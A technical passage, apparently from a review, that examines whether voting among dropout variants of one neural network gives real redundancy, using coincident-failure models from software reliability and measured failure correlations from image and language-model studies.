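In the worked example, the variance of θ is 0.0301 and ρ is 0.0301 / (0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.63. A common way to interpret such a correlation is to convert it into an effective number of versions:

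N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) applies this formula to repeated attempts by one language model at the same mathematics problem. In its example, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each version scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it succeeds, and the scores are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one score divided by N. A correlation of ρ between the scores multiplies that by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the average varies as much as it would with fewer independent versions.

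For three variants with a correlation ρ of 0.63, the effective number is about 1.3. Adding more variants would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.6 here.

The effective number does not measure how often a vote fails. Two base models can have the same failure rate and the same correlation and still give very different results when their variants vote:

| | Base model A | Base model B |
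|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs | 45% of masks fail on 11.1% of inputs | All masks fail on 2.2% of inputs |
| Other inputs | No masks fail | 2.9% of masks fail |
| Failure rate of one variant | 5% | 5% |
| Failure correlation | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Effective number, three variants | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Failure rate of a vote among three | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Failure rate of a vote among very many | 0% | 2.2% |

Model B is the better choice with three variants, but model A is better with hundreds because no input makes it fail under a majority of masks. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together. An engineer who has estimated θ(x) on a set of test inputs can calculate the failure rate of any vote directly, without the effective number.

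### Mask overlap and the base model

A more specific reason for dropout variants to share their hard inputs is that they share most of their parts. At a dropout rate of 10 per cent, about 90 per cent of the units in one variant are also in another. A connection between two units that dropout can switch off works only when both units are on, so about 81 per cent of these connections in one variant are also active in the other, with the same weights. The shared parts resemble the identity part of a replica in Gujarati and colleagues' model, but the failure correlation cannot be calculated from the overlap alone.

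The remaining units could still change many answers if the network depended heavily on them, but dropout training discourages this dependence by penalizing disagreement between masks.

Adding variants brings the system closer to the base model. As the number of random masks grows, the average of their outputs approaches the average over all masks, which the full network already approximates in a single run. A vote among many masks settles on the answer most masks give. That answer can differ from the one with the highest average probability, but when nine masks in ten are wrong about an input, the average will usually be wrong too.

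In their 2014 paper on dropout, Srivastava and colleagues measured how quickly the averages converge. On handwritten digits, they averaged the predictions of increasing numbers of randomly thinned networks and compared the error with that of one run of the rescaled network. The average needed about 50 thinned networks to match the single run. With more, it was slightly better, but the difference was well within one standard deviation.

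That result counts against a system with three or five variants, because averaging so few samples did worse than the ordinary network and took many times the computation. The experiment used averaging, not voting, and fewer samples might be enough at a lower dropout rate. In the worked example, the base model with dropout off would probably fail on about the same 4 per cent of inputs as a vote among very many masks. The three-variant vote, at 3.95 per cent, would then be better by 0.05 percentage points for three times the computation. Its much larger improvement over a single variant would come almost entirely from removing errors that the masks themselves had introduced.

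### Two methods instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one source. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. For one version from method A and one from method B,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

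The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. One version from each method can then fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the worked example, 90 per cent of method A's versions fail on each of the hard inputs, which make up 4 per cent of the total. If method B has the same failure rates but a different 4 per cent of hard inputs, each version still errs on 5 per cent of inputs overall. One version from each method would then fail together on only 0.12 per cent of inputs, half the rate for independent versions, compared with 3.26 per cent for two versions from the same method.

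Bishop describes a real case of negative correlation between programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. Two programs had faults in similar functions that calculated a single yes-or-no value. When they failed, one program always gave 1 and the other always gave 0. Whenever one was wrong, the other had to be right, so the two faults never caused a joint failure.

The model allows methods with different difficulty functions to have negatively correlated failures, but does not guarantee it. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) applies the model to neural networks and goes further, stating that such methods will have negatively correlated failures. But if 90 per cent of one method's versions and 60 per cent of another's fail in fog, and few of either fail in clear weather, the methods have different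 difficulty functions and their failures are still positively correlated. Littlewood and colleagues think positive correlation is more likely in practice and see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system.

Even so, a pair that mixes methods A and B fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because the product θ_Aθ_B cannot exceed the average of θ_A² and θ_B². This guarantee applies when the system fails only if both versions fail. It does not extend to two-out-of-three votes, where Littlewood and colleagues warn that mixing methods can make the system less reliable.

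Random masks on one base model count as a single method. An engineer could create a second by applying masks to different layers or using a different dropout rate. The two methods would have different difficulty functions, but they would share the same trained weights, so there is little reason to expect inputs that are hard for one to be easy for the other. A second base model with different training would be a more promising source of negative correlation, but would give up the saving that made dropout attractive.

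### Whether partial gains are enough

Defenders of dropout variants can accept this mathematics and still argue that the redundancy is worth having. Knight and Leveson's data partly support them. In their reply to critics, they report that the average three-program system failed on 0.004 per cent of tests, against 0.07 per cent for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program figure would have been about 0.0001 per cent. Failures with voting were therefore about 40 times as frequent as they would have been under independence, but still more than 15 times less frequent than with one program. Littlewood and colleagues warn that these are averages, and that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

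Knight and Leveson's programmers made similar mistakes, but the vote did so well because most of their programs passed even the hardest tests. In the published counts, at most eight of the 27 programs failed any one test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right on every one of the million tests. The average correlation between two programs' failures was only about 0.02, which was enough to refute independence decisively but is far below the 0.63 in the worked example. Voting among dropout variants can bring a comparable gain only if most masks get most of the hard inputs right, and in that case the base model will probably get them right too.

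Partial diversity could also help detect errors. Suppose the three variants in the worked example raise an alarm whenever they disagree, and that variants which fail on the same input give the same wrong answer. The alarm would then catch about 26 per cent of the vote's errors. It would also raise false alarms on about 4 per cent of all inputs, roughly four for each error caught. Some applications could tolerate that many false alarms, but the alarm would miss the other 74 per cent of errors because all three variants would agree on the wrong answer.

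### Choosing masks instead of drawing them

Another reply is that masks don't have to be drawn at random. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, study versions that are not independent draws. On each input, the chance of a joint failure becomes θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) plus a covariance term, which depends on how the choice of one version affects the choice of the other. The term can be positive, for example if two teams test their programs on the same cases, or negative, which Salako and Strigini suggest trying to achieve by requiring the teams to use different algorithms. For dropout, the equivalent is to choose the second mask based on the first.

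Pairing masks carefully is not enough by itself to prevent joint failures. In the worked example, 90 per cent of masks fail on a hard input. If every mask still appears as often as before, both members of a pair must fail on that input at least 80 per cent of the time, however the masks are paired. Careful pairing could reduce joint failures from 3.26 per cent of inputs to 3.2 per cent at best.

A larger improvement requires favouring unusual masks, the one in ten that gets a given hard input right. The theorem does not limit how much this selection can help. The gain depends on whether the same masks are right on many hard inputs. A two-out-of-three vote needs two of the chosen masks to be right on each hard input, while an alarm needs only one.

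Selecting masks by their test results can also make them look better than they are. With 1,000 test images, 40 would be hard, and a typical mask would get four of those right. If success on the hard images were pure chance, the best of 10,000 random masks would almost certainly get 12 or more right, but it would do no better than any other mask on new images. An engineer who chooses masks for low joint failure therefore has to measure that failure again on images not used to choose them.

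## How alike dropout variants are when measured

The failure correlation of 0.63 in the worked example was invented. Measurements on real networks exist, mostly for image classifiers and mostly from 2019 to 2021. In those studies, variants of one network resembled each other more than separately trained networks did. One study's figures imply a failure correlation of about 0.71 on an easier task and 0.78 on a harder one. There is less evidence on newer models. For language models, published tests measure how much the masks reduce accuracy, but not how often the variants fail on the same inputs.

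### Samples around one trained network

Training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, suspected that this explains why deep ensembles work so well. Separately trained networks would each settle on a different solution with its own pattern of predictions, while versions made from one trained network would all be small modifications of the same solution.

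They tested the idea on three collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about a million images in 1,000 classes). For CIFAR-10 they trained three convolutional networks, the usual type for images at the time, which correctly classified 64, 71 and 90 per cent of test images. They also trained the most accurate of these, ResNet20, on CIFAR-100, and the larger ResNet50 on ImageNet.

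Fort and colleagues drew many dropout samples from one trained network, each time applying dropout at a randomly chosen rate and recording the predictions. Some samples were therefore nearly intact and others badly damaged, whereas the versions in an N-version system would normally share one rate. They mention training with dropout only for the two weaker CIFAR-10 networks, at 10 per cent, so the stronger networks may never have learned to work with missing units. For comparison, they sampled around the trained network in three other ways, by moving the weights in random directions and by drawing new weights from two kinds of bell-shaped distribution fitted to weights from the last stages of training.

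Their measure was disagreement, the share of images on which a sample and the original network gave different answers. A less accurate sample has more errors with which to disagree, so they divided disagreement by the sample's error rate. They also worked out two reference values. If the sample's errors are unrelated to the original network's, disagreement is

d = (1 − a\*)a + (1 − a)a\* + (1 − a\*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

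Here a\* is the accuracy of the original network, a is the accuracy of the sample and C is the number of classes. The first two terms cover images that only one of the two gets right, and the last covers images on which they make different mistakes. At the other extreme, the sample is a copy of the original network with some answers changed at random, and

d = (C − 1)(a\* − a)/(Ca\* − 1)

Suppose there are ten classes, and the base model is right 90 per cent of the time and the variant 85 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 23.3 per cent of inputs, or 1.56 after division by the variant's error rate. The randomly altered copy would disagree with the base model on 5.6 per cent, or 0.38 after the same division. Random damage alone therefore produces some disagreement, and a variant can differ from its base model without correcting any of the base model's errors.

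Across the networks and datasets in the study, separately trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement much better than any of the four ways of sampling around one network. Even so, the separate networks disagreed less than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Their advantage over the samples grew as the task became harder and the network stronger, so a better base model may not yield more diverse variants.

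Fort and colleagues also plotted the weakest network's predictions in two dimensions, with similar predictions close together. Samples from all four methods, including dropout, stayed near the network they came from and did not overlap with samples from another training run. Some samples had weights relatively far from the original network's but still gave similar predictions. This is direct evidence against judging diversity by how few units two masks share.

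When researchers varied the random starting weights and the order of the training examples separately, each change made the predictions more diverse, but changing the starting weights had the larger effect. Dropout variants of one base model share both the starting weights and the training order.

More favourably for dropout, wrong answers were much more likely to change than right ones in samples drawn around the CIFAR-100 network. Fort and colleagues fitted a simple model in which a right answer changes with probability p and a wrong one with probability p^0.22. Under this model, a sample that changed 1 per cent of the right answers would change about 36 per cent of the wrong ones. This would help an alarm based on disagreement, but it would help a vote much less, because with 100 classes a wrong answer that changes at random nearly always becomes another wrong answer.

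The case for dropout depends partly on variants disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tested this for several methods, drawing five versions by each, by showing photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles. The versions should disagree because no answer could be right. Fort and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all the versions give the same probabilities and rises as those probabilities differ more.

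| Source of the five versions | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
| Bell-shaped distribution, weights varying together | 0.087 |
| Bell-shaped distribution, weights varying independently | 0.034 |

There is no figure for dropout here. The results of the four single-run methods differ by more than a factor of four, so they are a poor guide to what dropout would have scored.

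### How often the variants fail together

Disagreement is only a rough guide to redundancy, because two versions that disagree may both be wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed orthogonal dropout, published figures closer to what an engineer needs. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared Monte Carlo dropout (30 runs per image) to a deep ensemble of five networks. For each method, they report the average accuracy of the individual versions and a measure called inter-rater agreement.

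Zhang and colleagues do not print a formula for this measure. They cite a 2003 survey of diversity measures by Ludmila Kuncheva and Christopher Whitaker, who define it on right-or-wrong records, not on the classes that the versions choose. In their definition,

κ = 1 − D / (2q(1 − q))

where q is the average failure rate of a version and D is the share of cases in which one of two versions is right and the other wrong, averaged over all pairs. If the versions fail equally often, κ is the same as the failure correlation ρ. Each version then fails alone on a share D/2 of inputs, so the chance that a second version fails when the first has failed is

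1 − D/(2q) = q + κ(1 − q)

For dropout on CIFAR-10, q is 0.066 and κ is 0.708, which gives 0.066 + 0.708 × 0.934, or about 73 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

| Versions | Failure rate of one version | Inter-rater agreement | Chance that a second version fails when one has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.708 | 73% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.581 | 61% |
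| Monte Carlo dropout, CIFAR-100 | 28.7% | 0.776 | 84% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 27.3% | 0.652 | 75% |

If failures were independent, the last column would match the failure rate, which is 6.6 per cent in the first two rows. At the rates in the table, two dropout variants would fail together on about 4.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, 11 times the 0.44 per cent expected if failures were independent. Two separately trained networks would fail together on about 4.0 per cent, still nine times the expected rate.

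Separately trained networks therefore share fewer failures than dropout variants, but the two methods are much closer to each other than to independence. By the usual formula, five dropout variants on CIFAR-10 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent versions, and five separately trained networks to about 1.5.

The difference matters more when disagreement between models is used as an alarm. When one dropout variant is wrong about a CIFAR-10 image, another is right 27 per cent of the time, so comparing the two would catch at least 27 per cent of the first one's errors. With separately trained networks, the figure would be at least 39 per cent. These are averages over test images that resemble the training images, and particular pairs could do better or worse.

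### What averaging the variants gains

Zhang and colleagues also compared the accuracy of a single ordinary network with that of Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Their comparison adds two datasets, CUB-200 (a small collection of bird photographs) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They took the Wide ResNet figures from another group's earlier work.

| Images and network | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
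|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 73.0% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| CUB-200, ResNet50 | 50.1% | 50.2% | 55.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet50 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 79.8% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

Dropout clearly improved accuracy over a single network only in the first row. It added 0.3 points or less in the next three rows, and with the Wide ResNet its accuracy was slightly lower than the single network's. The deep ensemble improved accuracy in every row, by 0.6 to 5.5 points.

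The gain from combining dropout variants depends on the baseline. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the average variant classified 71.3 per cent of images correctly, and averaging 30 variants raised this to 73.3 per cent. This was only 0.3 points better than an ordinary network, for 30 times the computation, so most of the two-point gain came from correcting errors that the masks had caused.

Dropout improved the networks' probabilities more than their accuracy. A classifier's calibration error is the typical gap between how confident it is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout reduced calibration error from 0.141 to 0.090 with ResNet18, and from 0.086 to 0.050 with the Wide ResNet. So dropout can make a network's confidence more realistic even when the number of errors stays the same. A system that only counts votes for classes would lose this benefit, because it discards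 the averaged probabilities.

### How many separate networks a dropout ensemble is worth

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) compares ensembles by their "deep ensemble equivalent", the smallest number of separately trained networks whose averaged predictions are as good as the ensemble's. It judges predictions by the probability they assign to the right answer, after adjusting each ensemble's overall confidence so that a badly set level does not distort the ranking. A score of 5 means that the ensemble predicts as well as five separately trained networks, however many runs it needs.

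They tested dropout on two designs, VGG16 and a Wide ResNet, both trained with dropout.

| Images and network | Equivalent of 5 variants | Equivalent of 100 variants | Error of a single network | Error of 100 variants | Error of 100 separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.83% | 5.79% | 4.39% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.70% | 3.64% | 2.83% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 25.44% | 25.60% | 19.88% |
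| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 1.3 | 1.5 | 19.31% | 19.22% | 15.77% |

A hundred dropout variants were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.5 separately trained networks. The 1.1 was for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where a single ordinary network also scored 1.1, so the variants gave no real gain. The 100 variants reduced the error there by only 0.04 percentage points, whereas five separate networks reduced it by about one percentage point, to 4.79 per cent.

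The position of the masks probably explains part of the VGG16 result. Ashukha and colleagues used a high dropout rate, 50 per cent, but only around the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Every variant therefore extracted the same features from the image and differed only in how it used them. The researchers had tried adding more dropout layers, but each addition made the network worse, whether or not dropout was left on after training. An engineer may therefore have little room to make variants more diverse this way.

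They also tested another way of producing versions that takes little computation, which was to give the network randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image. This is a form of the input diversity that Machida describes, and it needs no masks. With 100 altered copies, a single VGG16 network's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.83 to 5.19 per cent. Using a different dropout mask for each copy as well brought no further benefit, with an error of 5.21 per cent. The same was true of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, which had an error of 3.40 per cent without masks and 3.44 per cent with them.

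These comparisons used averaged probabilities and ordinary test images, so they did not test voting or performance under unusual conditions. Ashukha and colleagues tested other methods on ImageNet but report no dropout result there. Still, their conclusion is consistent with the failure correlations from Zhang and colleagues' data, although the two groups used different networks and measures.

### Newer models

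These image results are old, but they remain good evidence about small classifiers, which are still in use. In 2026, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional blocks to sort telescope detections. They cite Fort and colleagues for the view that separate training explores different solutions in a way that Monte Carlo dropout does not.

The same results cannot show how variants of a large language model would behave. The image networks had at most tens of millions of weights, while language models can have hundreds of billions. The image networks output one label in a single pass, while a language model generates an answer over many steps and can correct an early mistake or make further errors because of it. Fort and colleagues found a wider gap with stronger networks, but their largest was a ResNet50, and extending that trend to models thousands of times larger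 would be speculation.

In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested dropout variants in a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates what noise to remove. The researchers ran up to 20 dropout variants of this network at every step and combined their estimates. They measured picture quality by FID, a score that is lower when generated images are more like real ones. On CIFAR-10, the score was 4.83 without dropout and 5.85 with the best way of combining the variants, so dropout made the pictures worse.

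Separate training did not improve the pictures either. Averaging five separately trained networks gave a score of 4.98, compared with 4.79 for the average single network. It did slightly reduce the error in the noise estimates, from 0.0284 to 0.0280, while averaging dropout variants increased it by 0.0002. Averaging therefore cancelled some of the separate networks' errors, but it did not cancel enough of the dropout variants' errors to make up for the damage from the masks.

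The study provides little evidence about independence for designers of voting systems, since a generated picture has no single right answer and the versions did not vote. It does illustrate a practical obstacle, which is that the network used for larger pictures of faces had not been trained with dropout, so the researchers omitted dropout from those experiments.

### Dropout in language models

The same obstacle applies to most large language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes how dropout fell out of use. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, leading language models of 2018 to 2020, used a dropout rate of 10 per cent. The developers of LLaMA, released in 2023, do not report using any. Dropout was used to reduce overfitting, and a model that sees each piece of its training text only once has little chance to overfit.

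Liu and colleagues then tested whether models do better without dropout. They trained BERT and two sizes of another model, Pythia, both without dropout and with a rate of either 10 or 30 per cent. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Models that used dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training also did worse than those that never used it. The largest model had 1.4 billion weights, which is small for a language model today, but the finding agrees with what developers of larger ones do. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) describes dropout as out of favour in large models and gives the Qwen2.5 family as an example. Neither paper covers the closed models of the leading AI companies.

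An engineer can still switch off units in a model trained without dropout, but training hasn't prepared the network for missing units, so the mask simply damages it. Gal and Ghahramani's argument that each variant is a plausible model of the data also doesn't apply, because it depends on training with dropout.

Liu and colleagues also found that one editing method changed individual facts more successfully in models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, while a network trained without it keeps the fact in one place. If so, applying a dropout mask to a model trained without dropout would sometimes remove the only copy of a fact. Different masks would remove different facts, so the variants would fail on different questions. But most of these would be new failures on questions that the full model answers correctly, and the full model's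 own errors would remain.

The broadest test of dropout masks in language models covers older, smaller models. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, tested 19 models with 4 million to 355 million weights, including BERT and GPT-2. They trained the models further on true-or-false questions, half about facts in a text and half about how an everyday situation would continue. They then ran each model 100 times on 200 test questions with dropout at 10 per cent, a typical rate for training such models.

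Ten of the 19 models were more accurate with dropout off. The worst affected, a version of RoBERTa specialised in answering questions, fell from 73.5 to 49.7 per cent with dropout on. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, since half of the statements were true. DeBERTa-v3-base, the most accurate of the five models that lost most, fell from 80 to 70 per cent. The other nine models lost nothing, and size did not predict which models lost accuracy, so an engineer has to test each base model individually.

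At a dropout rate of 60 per cent, accuracy fell by 27 points on the factual questions but by only one point on the everyday situations. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that recalling facts depends on stable internal patterns that dropout disrupts. A simpler explanation is that the models had little accuracy to lose on the everyday situations. Even at the lower rate, four of the five best models scored between 46 and 54 per cent on them, about the same as guessing.

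Caiado and Hahsler measured how much accuracy varied from run to run, and they call a model robust if it stays accurate and varies little. This does not measure diversity, because two variants that are each right 80 per cent of the time may fail on the same questions or on entirely different ones. None of these language-model studies reports the failure correlation, although calculating it would take only the right-or-wrong record of every run on every question, which such experiments produce anyway.

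Developers can also reintroduce dropout after the main training. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) does this for the router, a small component that selects a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts, for each piece of text. The router gets some additional training with dropout and then runs under several masks. The method averages the router's scores before selecting any experts, so the model still produces only one answer. In a voting system, the router would instead select experts separately under each mask, and the model would produce an answer for each selection. Making versions this way would take little compute, and they would use different parts of a large model, but the experts would have the same training data and much the same errors.

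*Dropout-GRPO* turns dropout back on during later training as a source of controlled randomness. The method must recreate its dropout masks exactly, so it generates them from a stored seed, the number that starts a random number generator. An engineer building an N-version system could use the same technique to keep a fixed version of a very large model by storing one number.

### Repeated sampling from one model

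Language models have a simpler source of variation than dropout masks. The model picks each word, or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it calculates, so running it again with a different seed can produce different reasoning and a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Taking the most common answer from several runs is effectively an N-version system.

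Nitarach tested such a system on 50 olympiad-level math problems, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model attempted each problem up to eight times, and a weighted vote decided the answer. Over 21 runs of the full competition, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems.

Nitarach cites an analysis by the competition's organisers in which at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, so all 20 failed on about 4.5. If the attempts failed independently, all 20 would fail on only about one problem in a million, even if each attempt were wrong half the time. Some problems are hard for this model, and a new seed seldom changes that. With 100 attempts, at least one was right on about 49 of the problems.

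Nitarach nevertheless concludes that the correlation between attempts is already at or below zero, based on 19 estimates from four models. The estimates do not support this. For a problem on which v of N attempts are right, the formula is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)], where p̂ = v/N

Replacing v with Np̂ reduces the expression to −1/(N − 1), whatever the model answered. The result is always −0.5 for three attempts, −0.14 for eight and −0.07 for 16, which are the values in the paper. The formula also does not work for problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, so Nitarach left out these problems, which show shared failure most clearly. The correlation that matters to a voting system comes from differences in difficulty between problems, so no calculation on one problem at a time can detect it.

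In the same experiment, Nitarach tried to make the attempts more diverse by giving them different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the goal. Three mixtures of instructions led to 38, 40 and 40 solved problems, which is no clear change from the usual 39.3 because the score typically varied by 1.7 from run to run. Changing the temperature changed the score by at most 2.3 problems. Replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family, again with eight attempts, reduced the average to 31. The quality of the base model affected the score much more than how versions were drawn from it.

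Voting solved 39.3 problems, while 45.5 were solved at least once. Part of the gap arises because the vote used eight attempts and the other count used 20. But on some problems the model found the right answer and a more common wrong one outvoted it. Nitarach suggests replacing the vote with a program that checks each answer, for instance by substituting it back into the problem. Such a program can accept a correct answer that only one attempt in 20 found. Many mathematical answers can be checked this way, but a traffic-sign classifier has nothing comparable to check its answer against.

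Eckhardt and Lee's theorem applies to both repeated sampling and random dropout, because both draw versions independently from one trained model. Sampling has the practical advantage of leaving the network intact and working on models trained without dropout. Dropout masks would be worth adding if they solved problems that sampling with new seeds almost never solves. Testing this would require running both methods on the same problems the same number of times, which none of these studies does.

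## Whether masks can be designed to fail differently

The failure correlations measured so far came from random masks on networks trained with ordinary dropout. Some researchers accept that such variants are too alike but think better masks would help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the variants are similar because they share most of their weights and come from a single training run. Durasov and colleagues add that ordinary dropout training, in which each unit has to work with any combination of the others, makes predictions under different masks more alike. If this is right, versions that share fewer weights and train more separately should fail together less often.

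### Raising the dropout rate

The simplest way to reduce sharing is to switch off more units. Raising the dropout rate from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the share of one variant's units that another also uses from 90 to 50 per cent, and a rate of 80 per cent cuts it to 20 per cent. But each variant then has fewer units, so it makes more errors. When Durasov and colleagues searched for the best rate for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, they settled on about 10 per cent.

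Whitaker and Whitley (2022), in *Prune and Tune Ensembles*, applied 50 per cent dropout throughout several networks and trained them for only 16 passes through the data. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 81 to 73 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 49 to 38 per cent on CIFAR-100. Part of the decline came from the short training, because networks learn more slowly with so much dropout.

A loss of this size would cancel almost any gain from diversity. If three variants were each right 73 per cent of the time and failed independently, their majority vote would still be wrong on 18 per cent of images, compared with 19 per cent for the single network without dropout.

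### Choosing masks after training

*Dropout Strikes Back* keeps the dropout rate the same and changes which units each mask keeps. Many units in a trained layer have nearly the same output as one another, so a random mask may keep several near-duplicates and lose every unit of some other kind. The method measures the correlation between each pair of units on sample data. It then draws masks from a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items:

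P(the mask keeps exactly the units in S) ∝ det(C_S)

C_S is the correlation matrix of the units in S, and det denotes the determinant. For two units with correlation c, the determinant is 1 − c², so a mask that keeps two uncorrelated units is about five times as likely as one that keeps two units with a correlation of 0.9.

Choosing masks this way needs no further training, and an engineer can draw the masks once and store them. The researchers found that the chosen masks estimated uncertainty better than random ones, even with only ten masks. In one experiment, they split a set of concrete measurements at the median of one feature, trained on one half and tested on the other. With random masks, 55 per cent of the test cases had higher uncertainty than 80 per cent of the training cases, compared with 70 per cent of the test cases with the chosen masks. The results varied widely between splits.

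The researchers did not measure whether the variants fail on different inputs, and there is reason to doubt that they do. The method makes the units within one mask dissimilar, but two masks can each keep a unit from every group of similar units, and the two variants then compute much the same thing. In the image experiments, the researchers applied the masks only to the input of the last layer, so all variants extracted the same features from the image.

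Eckhardt and Lee's theorem also still applies, because the method draws each mask independently. Favouring certain masks changes the difficulty function, but the average pair still fails together at least as often as it would if failures were independent.

### Fixed masks with a chosen overlap

Masksembles, the method of Durasov and colleagues, fixes the masks before training and lets the designer control how much they overlap. The designer chooses the number of masks N, the number of units M each mask keeps, and a scale S. The procedure starts with N lists of M × S zeros. It changes M randomly chosen zeros in each list to ones, then deletes any position that is zero in every list, since no version would use that unit.

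Each mask keeps a given position with probability 1/S, so two masks have about M/S units in common. At S = 1 the masks are identical, at S = 2 they share half of their units, and at S = 5 they share a fifth. Durasov and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of shared units by the number that either mask keeps, which gives roughly

(M/S) / (2M − M/S) = 1/(2S − 1)

Reducing the overlap between masks requires either a larger stored network or smaller versions. With four masks and S = 2, a layer needs nearly twice as many units as each version uses. If the layer cannot grow, each version can use only about half of the layer's units.

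Durasov and colleagues let the network grow in their main CIFAR-10 test. Four Masksembles versions together reached 92 per cent accuracy, the same as four separately trained networks, compared with 90 per cent for Monte Carlo dropout and 89 per cent for a single network. The stored model was 2.3 times the size of a single network instead of four times, and training took 16 minutes instead of 40. On ImageNet they kept the size fixed, with less favourable results:

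| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mask overlap | Accuracy | Calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 71% | 0.07 | 50 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.7 | 72% | 0.03 | 55 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.3 | 71% | 0.02 | 60 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.2 | 70% | 0.02 | 70 hours |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 69% | 0.03 | 80 hours |
| Four separate networks | – | 74% | 0.02 | 200 hours |

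Less overlap made the networks' confidence more realistic but reduced accuracy. No setting beat the single network by more than one point.

Durasov and colleagues also measured disagreement between versions on CIFAR-10, dividing it by the error rate as Fort and colleagues did. Masksembles came close to separately trained networks, which disagreed most. But each version in this test had as many units as the single network, so the stored model had to be larger. The researchers did not report how often versions failed on the same image.

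Zhang and colleagues compared Masksembles with their own method, using five masks in a network of roughly the original size. Masksembles beat a single ResNet18 by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. In their other four comparisons it did worse than a single network, by as much as 6.2 points on Tiny ImageNet. Keeping the network near its original size probably explains much of the difference from Durasov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result.

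### Disjoint masks, one version at a time

Orthogonal dropout, Zhang and colleagues' method, removes the overlap completely. Its simplest form divides the weights into five sets at random. The full method chooses them more carefully and builds one version at a time:

1. **Pre-training.** Train all the weights that no earlier version has taken, for 200 passes through the training data.
2. **Mask search.** Give each weight a score, which starts in proportion to the weight's size. Then hold the weights still and adjust the scores for 20 passes, running the network with only its top-scoring weights. The weights with the highest scores at the end, a fifth of the original total, form the version's mask.
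3. **Fine-tuning.** Train only the chosen weights for another 200 passes.
4. **Removal.** Set those weights aside for good and begin the next version with the rest.

Masking the last layer made the individual versions much worse, so all five share that layer, with its weights frozen at random values.

Disjoint masks made the versions more diverse. The simplest form of these masks gave an inter-rater agreement of 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.655 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.708 and 0.776 for Monte Carlo dropout. This is almost as low as for a deep ensemble (0.581 and 0.652). These figures imply that when one version fails on a CIFAR-10 image, another has a 62 per cent chance of failing too, compared with 73 per cent for Monte Carlo dropout.

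The extra diversity did not always improve accuracy:

| Versions combined | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random disjoint masks | 94.3% | 75.1% |
| Disjoint masks with mask search | 94.9% | 76.3% |
| Disjoint masks with mask search and frozen last layer | 95.1% | 77.7% |
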